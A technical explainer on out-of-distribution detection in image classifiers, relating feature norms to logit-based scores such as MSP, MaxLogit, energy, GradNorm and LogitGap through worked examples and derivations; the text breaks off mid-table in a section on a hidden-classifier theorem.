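# Feature norm as classifier confidence and its link to logit-based detection of unfamiliar inputs

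## Background: how a classifier scores classes and how unfamiliar inputs are detected

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The list has no entry for "something else", so a network trained only on animals will label a photograph of a street sign as some animal, and may give that label a high probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such inputs so that a system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID).

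The simplest detectors reuse numbers the classifier already computes. One is the feature norm, the length of the activation vector from which the network derives its class scores. Familiar images often produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the norm may indicate whether an image is familiar. But a longer vector also tends to widen the gaps between class scores, which raises the network's confidence whether or not that confidence is justified.

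### From an image to a prediction

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants called biases, and passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The activations of the last hidden layer form the feature vector h, and its Euclidean length is the feature norm r. A final linear layer turns h into one raw score, or logit, for each of the K classes:

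z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is the weight vector of class k and b_k its bias.

Take a network with three classes and only three neurons in its last hidden layer (real networks have hundreds or thousands). For a photograph of a cat, the layer computes 3, −2 and 4. ReLU turns these into h = (3, 0, 4), so r = √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. The linear layer then gives:

| Class | Weight vector | Bias | Logit | Softmax probability |
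|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, −0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 4 | 0.844 |
| Dog | (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) | −1 | 2 | 0.114 |
| Truck | (−0.5, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.042 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which converts the scores to positive numbers that sum to one. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the network predicts cat with probability 54.6 / 64.7 = 84%.

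Engineers can soften or sharpen these probabilities by dividing all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat's probability falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction doesn't change.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.17 for the cat photograph above, and would be 3.17 if the correct label were truck. Most recipes also include weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that pulls them towards zero. Cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, so widening the gaps between logits keeps lowering the loss even after the network classifies every training image correctly, while weight decay limits how wide the gaps grow.

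Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of architecture on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of examples per class, and followed the networks into this late stage. The last layer settled into a regular pattern that they named neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class gather at their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as K equally spaced directions can. The angle between any two is 120 degrees for three classes, and its cosine is −1/9 for ten. The class weight vectors line up with those means and also become equally long, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest. These results describe training images. In the experiments of *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization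 in Deep Learning* (2022), a standard network, ResNet18, did not show the same collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, so there is little reason to expect it on images of unknown classes. The degree of collapse on training data is still informative about detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that networks with similar collapse measurements tend to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

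### The detection task and its measures

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. It accepts an image as familiar if the image's score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. As Wei, Xie and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), practitioners commonly set the threshold so that a high share of ID images, such as 95%, passes. This requires no OOD images, which helps because nobody has a representative sample of everything a deployed network might receive.

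In the standard version of the task, an input is unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes the network learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution (ID) for a network that learned dogs, and a car as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network that learned only animals.

Two measures dominate the literature. Suppose that a test set holds five ID and five OOD images, and that a detector gives them these scores:

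- ID: 10, 9, 7, 6, 3
- OOD: 8, 5, 4, 2, 1

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. With five ID and five OOD images, there are 25 pairs to compare. The ID images with scores of 10 and 9 each outscore all five OOD images, those with scores of 7 and 6 each outscore four, and the one with a score of 3 outscores two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

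FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them. It is therefore set at 3, the lowest ID score, and the OOD images scoring 8, 5 and 4 are also accepted, giving an FPR95 of 60%. If the lowest ID score rises from 3 to 5.5, AUROC rises only from 80% to 88%, while FPR95 falls from 60% to 20%. A few odd-looking ID images can therefore largely determine FPR95 while having little effect on AUROC, and which of two methods ranks higher may depend on the measure a paper reports.

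Papers also differ in which images they count as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues use OOD images, whereas Wei and colleagues use ID images. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but changes what FPR95 measures. The definition above takes ID as positive.

Researchers build test sets by training on one public dataset and borrowing unfamiliar images from others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten and one hundred classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues pair them with the following OOD sets:

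| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN has house numbers, Places365 has scenes, and iNaturalist has plants and animals. SSB-hard draws on 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-curated set of 5,879 images. Other papers add the scene collections SUN and LSUN.

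For the CIFAR datasets, the benchmark separates near-OOD from far-OOD images by content. Near-OOD images show distinct objects, as CIFAR images do, while far-OOD images show digits, patterns or scenery. That distinction is hard to draw for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so the benchmark sorts its OOD sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors. Poor results on ImageNet's near-OOD group are therefore partly due to the benchmark placing the harder sets there.

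### Three scores computed from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the most obvious score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, MSP distinguished CIFAR-10 images from SUN scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It also worked on text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

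MSP is less reliable when many classes look alike. A network may assign nearly all its probability to dogs but split it among several similar breeds, which gives a familiar image a low maximum probability. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed MaxLogit, the largest logit before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the change raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, although three of the five OOD sets in that average were synthetic noise or blobs.

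The third score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), combines all the logits in a smooth version of the maximum. The paper defines energy so that it is low for familiar inputs, so the detector uses the negative energy, called the "energy score" here.

| Score | Definition | Value for the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | max_k p_k | 0.844 |
| MaxLogit | max_k z_k | 4 |
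| Energy score | T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T) | 4.17 (with T = 1) |

Subtracting 3 from every logit in the example leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. MaxLogit, however, falls to 1 and the energy score to 1.17. Liu and colleagues show that at T = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals MaxLogit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction removes part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their illustration, a CIFAR-10 network receives one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN. MSP was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

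The energy score cut that network's average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and Textures. Zhang and colleagues later left one of the six sets, a resized version of LSUN, out of their benchmark because visible artifacts make its images too easy to detect.

Larger comparisons show no clear winner among the three. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the scores differ by only about half a point of AUROC. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, MaxLogit and energy reach about 89.5% on far-OOD images, against 85.2% for MSP, but all three are close to 76% on near-OOD images. The best score also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compared FPR95 for several ImageNet networks. MSP did best on a ResNet-50d (77.8%, against 86.1%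 for energy), energy did best on MobileNetV3 (64.3%, against 75.0% for MSP), and MaxLogit narrowly led on a Swin Transformer.

### Overconfidence and short feature vectors

A common complaint about these detectors is that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the architecture itself causes this. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits grow at constant rates that almost always differ between classes, so the gaps between them widen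 without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this but does not prevent it.

The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, whose pixel values have a ceiling. Hein and colleagues found milder overconfidence on real images. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with weight decay, had a mean top probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on the house numbers in SVHN. A mean of 0.800 is far too high for a network that has learned only animals and vehicles, but it is still lower than the mean for familiar images, and MSP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 85%. Detection only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones, so overconfidence does not by itself rule it out.

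The lower average may reflect a more general pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated digits and added noise to photographs by increasing amounts, and found that the signal in the network's later layers shrank as the distortion grew. With little signal left, the biases dominate the output, and the prediction drifts towards a constant that roughly matches the class frequencies in the training data. They saw the same drift across eight datasets of images and text, though not for adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to mislead the network. The finding is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to realistic unfamiliar images.

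Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise start from the observation that ID images often have larger feature norms than OOD images, and explain it by treating the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden in the layer. The pattern has exceptions. In the experiments of *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), OOD images produced large norms in the last block of layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the norm separated them from ID images much better one block earlier. On ImageNet the pattern can reverse. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that OOD images from NINCO tend to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images, so a detector that rejects images with small norms would accept OOD images more readily than ID ones.

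## What the algebra shows: how the feature norm enters MaxLogit, energy and softmax scores

Scores built from logits depend on the feature norm, whether or not the norm is a good sign of familiarity for a given network. A logit is a dot product plus a bias, and the dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

z_k = r · |w_k| · cos θ_k + b_k

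Here |w_k| is the length of the weight vector of class k, and θ_k is the angle between that vector and h. The weights and biases stay fixed once training ends, so a new image can affect the logits only through the length of its feature vector and its angles to the class weights. For the cat photograph, whose feature vector has length 5, the pieces are:

| Class | Weight length | Cosine | Norm × weight length × cosine | Bias | Logit |
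|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.917 | 0.873 | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog | 0.700 | 0.857 | 3.0 | −1 | 2 |
| Truck | 1.145 | 0.087 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The feature norm multiplies every class's logit, apart from the bias, by the same factor. Without biases, changing the norm scales the gaps between logits but cannot change which class has the highest logit.

### Lengthening a feature vector without turning it

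Suppose the feature vector h keeps its direction while its length r grows, so h = r · u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Ignoring biases for now, each logit is r · a_k, where a_k = |w_k| cos θ_k is the logit per unit of length. MaxLogit is r times the largest a_k, so it is linear in r.

The energy score at T = 1 is E(r) = log Σ_k exp(r · a_k). Differentiating once and then again gives:

dE/dr = Σ_k p_k a_k

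d²E/dr² = Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)²

The slope of the energy score in r is the average of the a_k, weighted by the softmax probabilities. The second derivative is the variance of the a_k under the same weights. A variance cannot be negative, so the energy score is convex in r and its slope never decreases as r grows. At r = 0 every class has probability 1/K, so the slope is the plain average of the a_k. If the class weight vectors sum to zero, that average is zero, so the energy score never falls as the feature vector gets longer.

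Ordinary training favours this condition. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k) · h, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_k and the y_k each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore does not change the sum of the class weights, and weight decay shrinks it. The evenly spread weights of neural collapse sum to zero. If the sum is far from zero, lengthening the feature vector can lower the energy score at first. With three classes and a_k of 0.5, −1 and −1, the score is 1.10 at r = 0, drops to 0.87 at r = 1 and rises to 1.52 at r = 3.

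MSP needs no such condition. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

MSP = 1 / Σ_k exp(−r · (a_max − a_k))

where a_max is the largest of the a_k. None of the gaps a_max − a_k is negative, so lengthening the vector never lowers MSP. It starts at 1/K for r = 0 and tends to 1 if a single class leads. If two classes tie for the lead, it tends to 1/2, however long the vector becomes.

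An example shows how differently the three scores respond to the feature norm r. Suppose ten classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point as far apart as possible, so that the cosine between any two is −1/9. If the feature vector points along one of them, the logit is r for that class and −r/9 for each of the other nine.

| Norm r | MaxLogit | Energy score | Slope of energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
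| 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.68 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.9999 |

When the feature norm is small, the energy score barely changes as the norm grows, while MSP increases quickly. When the norm is large, the energy score is almost identical to MaxLogit, and MSP nearly stops changing.

As the top row shows, a feature vector of length near zero produces nearly equal probabilities, which suggests a way to train a detector. *GEODE* (2026) examines a penalty that pulls the feature vectors of synthetic OOD examples towards zero length. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, the penalty raised the AUROC of MSP by 3.8 points. But it ruined detectors based on the norm itself, so the gain for MSP probably did not come simply from unfamiliar images having shorter vectors.

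### How much of the norm remains after the softmax

The energy score can never stray far from MaxLogit. Call the largest logit M. The sum Σ_k exp(z_k / T) contains the term exp(M / T), and none of its K terms is larger. It therefore lies between exp(M / T) and K · exp(M / T). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives:

M ≤ energy score ≤ M + T log K

The energy score reaches the upper limit when all logits are equal and approaches the lower limit when a single logit dominates. At T = 1, the limits are 2.30 apart for ten classes and 6.91 apart for a thousand. If one ImageNet image has a MaxLogit more than 6.91 above another's, the energy score must rank the two images in the same order as MaxLogit does.

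MSP depends on the energy score's position within the band, because log MSP at T = 1 equals M minus the energy score. When the feature vector lengthens, M and the energy score both rise, and the subtraction cancels most of the increase. At r = 5 in the ten-class example, MaxLogit rises at a rate of 1 per unit of length and the energy score at 0.963, so log MSP rises at only 0.037.

Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the difference in performance between MSP and MaxLogit mainly to this cancellation. They write that the softmax normalises out much of the norm information. That is only partly right, because a detector uses the order of the scores and not their spacing. Any increasing function of MSP ranks images in the same way, and one such function is the log-odds:

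log (MSP / (1 − MSP)) = M − log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all classes except the top one

In the ten-class example this equals 10r/9 − log 9, which grows linearly with r. MSP therefore still ranks vectors in the same direction by length, even at 0.9999. In single-precision arithmetic, however, the order disappears beyond about r = 18, where MSP rounds to exactly 1. The softmax discards the common level of the logits but keeps their differences, which the norm still multiplies. The effect of length on MSP thus depends on how clearly one class leads, whereas MaxLogit rises with length even if two classes are tied.

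The scores also respond differently to logits below the largest. If the logit of a lower-ranked class k rises slightly, the energy score increases at the rate p_k, log MSP decreases at the same rate, and MaxLogit does not change. Shijo and colleagues attribute the three scores' different results to the sign of this effect. They found that the sign that helps detection varies between networks, and even between the second-largest logit and the two-hundredth. Their method therefore sets the sign for each rank separately, using artificial outliers made from training images.

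### When length outweighs alignment

MaxLogit multiplies length by cosine, so a long feature vector can score high even when it is poorly aligned with every weight vector. In the ten-class example, suppose one feature vector has length 5 and points exactly at class 1, while another has length 10 and points midway between classes 1 and 2, as might happen for an object that shares traits with both. The second vector's cosine is 2/3 with the weight vectors of classes 1 and 2, and −1/6 with each of the other eight.

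| Feature vector | Norm | Largest cosine | MaxLogit | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at class 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
| Midway between classes 1 and 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 7.36 | 0.50 |

MaxLogit and the energy score both rank the ambiguous vector as more familiar, the energy score by a wider margin because the tied runner-up adds to it. MSP ranks the two vectors in the opposite order. Which ranking is better depends on what the ambiguous image shows. The MSP ranking is wrong if the image shows a dog that could belong to either of two known breeds, since that input is familiar, but right if it shows an animal from no known class.

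The influence of the norm and the cosine on MaxLogit depends on how much each varies across images. Zhang and Xiang note that, with weight vectors of equal length and no biases, the logarithm of MaxLogit is log r plus log cos θ plus a constant. MaxLogit therefore ranks images mostly by norm if norms vary twofold while the largest cosines all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, but mostly by angle if the norms are nearly equal. Because MaxLogit fixes the relative weight of norm and cosine, Zhang and Xiang propose a score that weights them separately.

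### Weight lengths and biases

Assuming equal weight lengths and zero biases simplifies the algebra, but real classifiers only approximate these conditions. Zhang and Xiang justify equal weight lengths by neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues observed with equal numbers of training examples per class. Neural collapse may not occur when some classes have many more examples than others.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that when an image has similar cosines with several classes, the weight lengths and biases largely determine the maximum logit. An unfamiliar image may then score highly because it is assigned to a class with a long weight vector and a large bias. The cat photograph, for example, has cosines of 0.873 with cat and 0.857 with dog, yet its cat logit is 2 higher. Half of that lead comes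 from the bias of −1 for dog, and most of the rest from the longer weight vector for cat. If both weight vectors had length 0.9 and neither class had a bias, the lead would be 0.07.

Some of the results about r also fail when the classifier has biases. If the feature vector of the cat photograph keeps its direction, the logits are 0.8r for cat, 0.6r − 1 for dog and 0.1r + 0.5 for truck. Truck has the largest logit when r is below 0.71, so shortening the vector enough changes the predicted label from cat to truck. As r increases from 0, MSP falls from 0.55 to 0.43, where cat and truck tie, and then rises. When the vector is very short, the logits are close to the biases alone. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' observation that predictions drift towards a constant under heavy distortion.

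One remedy is to measure length from a different point. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) moves the origin of the feature space to a point o chosen so that w_k · (h − o) equals the full logit, including the bias. Such a point exists whenever the class weight vectors are linearly independent. For the three-neuron network it is (−5.8, −8, 7.6), and the cat's feature vector lies 12.4 from it, compared with 5 from zero. Both origins give the same logits, so the length that multiplies the cosine is partly a matter of convention when biases are large.

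*TriScore* (2026) handles the biases by subtracting from each logit its average over a set of ID images before computing the energy score, on the grounds that raw energy mixes evidence about the image with offsets that belong to the classes. The average logit of class k is w_k · m + b_k, where m is the average feature vector, so the centred logit is w_k · (h − m). The bias cancels, and the relevant length becomes the distance from h to m. Biases may often be too small to need this correction. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) leaves them out of its analysis partly because they made no significant difference in practice.

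### Length outside the span of the class weights

A more serious limit applies even when all weight vectors have the same length and every bias is zero. Feature vectors usually have more dimensions than there are classes, so the class weight vectors span only part of the feature space. The logits do not depend on the component of a feature vector orthogonal to that part.

To see this, split h into its projection Ph onto the span of the class weights and a remainder n at right angles to all of them. Since w_k · n = 0 for every class, z_k = w_k · Ph + b_k. The remainder still contributes to the norm, because r² = |Ph|² + |n|². It also lowers each cosine. If φ_k is the angle between w_k and the projection, then

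cos θ_k = (|Ph| / r) · cos φ_k

and so r · cos θ_k = |Ph| · cos φ_k. The remainder makes the vector longer by the factor r / |Ph| and divides every cosine by the same factor, and the two changes cancel exactly. MaxLogit thus measures the length of h as projected onto the winning weight vector. It does not measure the norm itself.

In the ten-class example, a feature vector of length 12 can have a projection of length 6 along class 1 and a remainder of length 10.4. Its cosine with class 1 is only 0.5, but it has the same logits as a vector of length 6 that points exactly at class 1. Its MaxLogit is therefore 6, its energy score 6.01 and its MSP 0.99. It scores higher on all three than the perfectly aligned vector of length 5.

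The remainder can be large because many dimensions of the feature space can lie outside the span. Zöngür and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space lie outside the span. This set of directions is called the null space of the weight matrix.

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) uses the null space to explain how a network can treat very different inputs as equivalent. Adding a null-space vector of any size to a layer's input leaves the layer's output unchanged. The paper illustrates this with an image that is visibly corrupted by noise but produces the same network output as the original. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ID image and an OOD image have identical energy scores if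 their feature vectors differ only by a null-space vector. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so a network cannot produce every feature vector that the algebra allows. The remaining range is still large, but the proof establishes only that such overlaps are possible, not how many real images they affect.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues extend the argument to directions that affect the logits only slightly. They use the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. Moving a feature vector by a distance d along the weakest direction outside the null space changes the logit vector by only d times the smallest nonzero singular value. They tried to remove both kinds of blind spot by adding a layer that reduces the number of features and by training the network to keep the smallest singular value large. On a 100-class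 subset of ImageNet, these techniques lowered the average FPR95 of an existing energy-based method from about 40% to about 36%, a modest improvement if these blind spots were the main cause of errors.

Other researchers treat the part of the feature vector outside the span as a source of evidence. Cook and colleagues proposed the ratio |Ph| / r, which is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the span. The remainder lowers every class cosine by this same factor. Wang and colleagues applied the ratio to BiT, a large ImageNet network, and it separated ImageNet images from Textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the logit-based and probability-based scores they tested. It did worse on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, which they attribute to the ratio containing no information about individual classes.

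Their own method, ViM, combines the two kinds of evidence. It finds the main directions in which training features vary and measures the length of whatever part of h lies outside them, called the residual. Written so that higher means more familiar, the score ranks images by

energy score − α · |residual|

where α is a constant that puts the residual on the same scale as the largest logit. With BiT, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. The minus sign matters for any detector based on the norm. A longer residual makes the whole feature vector longer, but here it counts as evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

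The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to h is a weighted sum of class weight vectors, so it has no component outside their span. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that activations outside the span therefore behave much like those of a network with random weights. Training encourages strong alignment along the class directions, and unfamiliar images may pick up some of it too. This may be why the part of h outside the span is informative. In their tests, the directions with little influence on the logits identified far-OOD images better than the full feature vector did.

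They also describe a direction along which moving h raises all logits by the same amount, so MaxLogit and the energy score rise while MSP stays the same. In many of the networks they examined, this direction nearly coincided with the one that has the smallest nonzero singular value, so h must move far along it to raise the logits much. One would expect this if the class weights nearly sum to zero, since no such direction exists when the sum is exactly zero.

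Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, divide the feature vector differently, into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. They describe logit-based methods as measuring only the parallel part. This is exactly true of MaxLogit without a bias, but not of the energy score or MSP, because the perpendicular part can have nonzero dot products with the weights of other classes, as they acknowledge elsewhere. For example, the vector midway between two classes has a parallel part of length 6.67. A vector of that length pointing straight at class 1 would have the same MaxLogit, but an energy score of 6.67 instead of 7.36 and an MSP of 0.99 instead of 0.50.

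### GradNorm and LogitGap

The norm is also a factor in scores whose definitions do not mention it. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which is based on the gradients used in training. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and compares a uniform distribution over the classes with the softmax output:

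D = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k − log K

GradNorm is the sum of the absolute derivatives of D with respect to all the weights of the last layer. The derivative with respect to the logit z_k is (p_k − 1/K) / T. The weight that connects neuron i to class k affects that logit in proportion to the activation h_i, so the derivative with respect to that weight is h_i · (p_k − 1/K) / T. Every derivative is a product of a neuron's term and a class's term, and the double sum splits accordingly:

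GradNorm = (1/T) · (Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|)

The sum over neurons is the L1 feature norm. The sum over classes measures how uneven the probabilities are. For the cat photograph at T = 1, the two sums are 7 and 1.02, giving a score of 7.15.

The class term can't exceed 2(1 − 1/K) and hardly changes once a network is very confident, so at that point GradNorm is nearly proportional to the L1 norm. Unlike MaxLogit, GradNorm also depends on activation in the null space, which has no effect on any class. If two feature vectors have identical logits, their class terms are equal, but the one with the larger L1 norm has the higher GradNorm. On ImageNet with a ResNetv2-101, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.3% for the product of the two terms, 74.7% for the L1 norm alone and 81.7% for the class term alone.

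The uniform target is important because using the predicted class instead changes the class term to 2(1 − MSP), which shrinks as confidence grows. Familiar images tend to have a larger norm but a smaller value of this term, so the two factors have opposite effects on the product. Huang and colleagues tested this variant and found that its scores for ID and OOD images overlapped heavily. With SUN as the OOD set, FPR95 was 48 points lower with the uniform target than with this variant.

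LogitGap, from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the average lead of the top logit over all the others:

LogitGap = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (M − z_k), summed over all classes except the top one

The cat logit of 4 leads the other two by 2 and 3, so LogitGap, the average lead, is 2.5. Without biases, every lead is proportional to the feature norm r, so LogitGap is too. Like MSP, LogitGap does not change when all logits rise by the same amount, but it keeps growing with r, whereas MSP levels off.

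Rearranging the sum gives K / (K − 1) times the difference between M and the average logit. If the class weights and biases each sum to zero, the average logit is zero for every image, and LogitGap ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does. Liang and colleagues observed that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits, which would keep the two rankings close. Their refined version departs further from MaxLogit by comparing the top logit only with those ranked 2 to N. It leaves out the least likely classes because their logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. They choose N using at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers derived from them.

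Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap accepts no more OOD images than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the softmax temperature T exceeds 2(K − 1). This threshold is 18 for ten classes and 1,998 for a thousand, so the theorem does not cover ordinary MSP with T = 1. At very high temperatures, MSP is approximately 1/K + (M − average logit)/(K · T). Its ranking then approaches that of LogitGap, so the theorem compares two nearly equivalent scores. Their main experiments use CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions by the cosine between normalised vectors, so the feature norm does not affect those results. It does affect their tests on ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

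## A theorem that reads the norm as a hidden classifier's confidence, and the experiments that test it

The algebra shows how a long feature vector raises the detection scores, but not why familiar images should have longer vectors. Some papers, such as *DAVIS* (2026), take this pattern as an observation and reason from it. Park and colleagues tried to derive it. They prove that, under a condition on the weights, the L1 norm of a layer (the sum of its absolute activations) equals the largest logit of a "hidden classifier", a simplified classifier they build from the network's own weights. On this view, familiar images have large norms for the same reason that classifiers tend to be more confident about them.

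### Building the hidden classifier

Take any hidden layer and write g for its activations. The layers above it turn g into logits, and for a single image that computation is linear. Each ReLU step then does the same as a diagonal matrix D(x) with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. If one more hidden layer lies between g and the logits, and there are no biases, then

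z = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · g) = W₂ · D(x) · W₁ · g = C(x) · g

The entry c_ki, in row k and column i of C(x), is the amount that one unit of activation in neuron i adds to the logit of class k. Different images switch on different neurons, so C(x) generally changes from image to image. But at the last hidden layer, g is the feature vector h and no ReLU remains before the logits, so C is the fixed matrix of class weights.

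The hidden classifier keeps the signs of these entries and discards their sizes. Let s_ki be +1 if c_ki is positive and −1 otherwise. The hidden logit of class k is

v_k = Σ_i s_ki · g_i

In the real classifier, a neuron with a weight of 0.9 for cat matters nine times as much as one with a weight of 0.1, but the two count equally in the hidden classifier.

For the correct class, Park and colleagues' theorem requires the sign s_ki to be +1 for every neuron that is on and −1 for every neuron that is off. For each wrong class, the sign vector must make an angle of more than 90 degrees with the activations, which makes the hidden logit negative. The hidden classifier then chooses the correct class, and its logit for that class equals the L1 norm.

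They expect training to bring a network close to this condition, because it shrinks the angle between the activations and the correct class's row of C(x) and widens the angles to the other rows. This argument leaves out the bias term in the logits. They argue that the results still hold as long as the network does not rely mainly on that term to tell the classes apart.

### How far the norm can exceed the hidden logit

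Real networks meet the condition only approximately, so the size of the error matters. The proof is the same for every layer and is written here for the feature vector h, with ‖h‖₁ for its L1 norm. Since |h_i| = sign(h_i) · h_i,

‖h‖₁ − v_k = Σ_i (sign(h_i) − s_ki) · h_i

If the two signs agree for a neuron, its term is zero. If they differ, the bracket is 2 or −2, and the term is 2|h_i|. No term is negative, so the norm is at least as large as every hidden logit. Replacing each |h_i| with the largest one gives the upper bound in the theorem:

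0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − v_k ≤ max_i |h_i| · Σ_i |sign(h_i) − s_ki|

For ReLU features, the exact gap is simpler than the bound. A neuron that is off contributes nothing, whatever its sign for class k. Only active neurons with a negative sign remain:

‖h‖₁ − v_k = 2 · (total activation of the neurons with s_ki = −1)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a cat photograph produces h = (3, 0, 4, 1), with an L1 norm of 8.

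| Class | Weight vector | Signs | Hidden logit | Activation against the class | Exact gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5) | + − + − | 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
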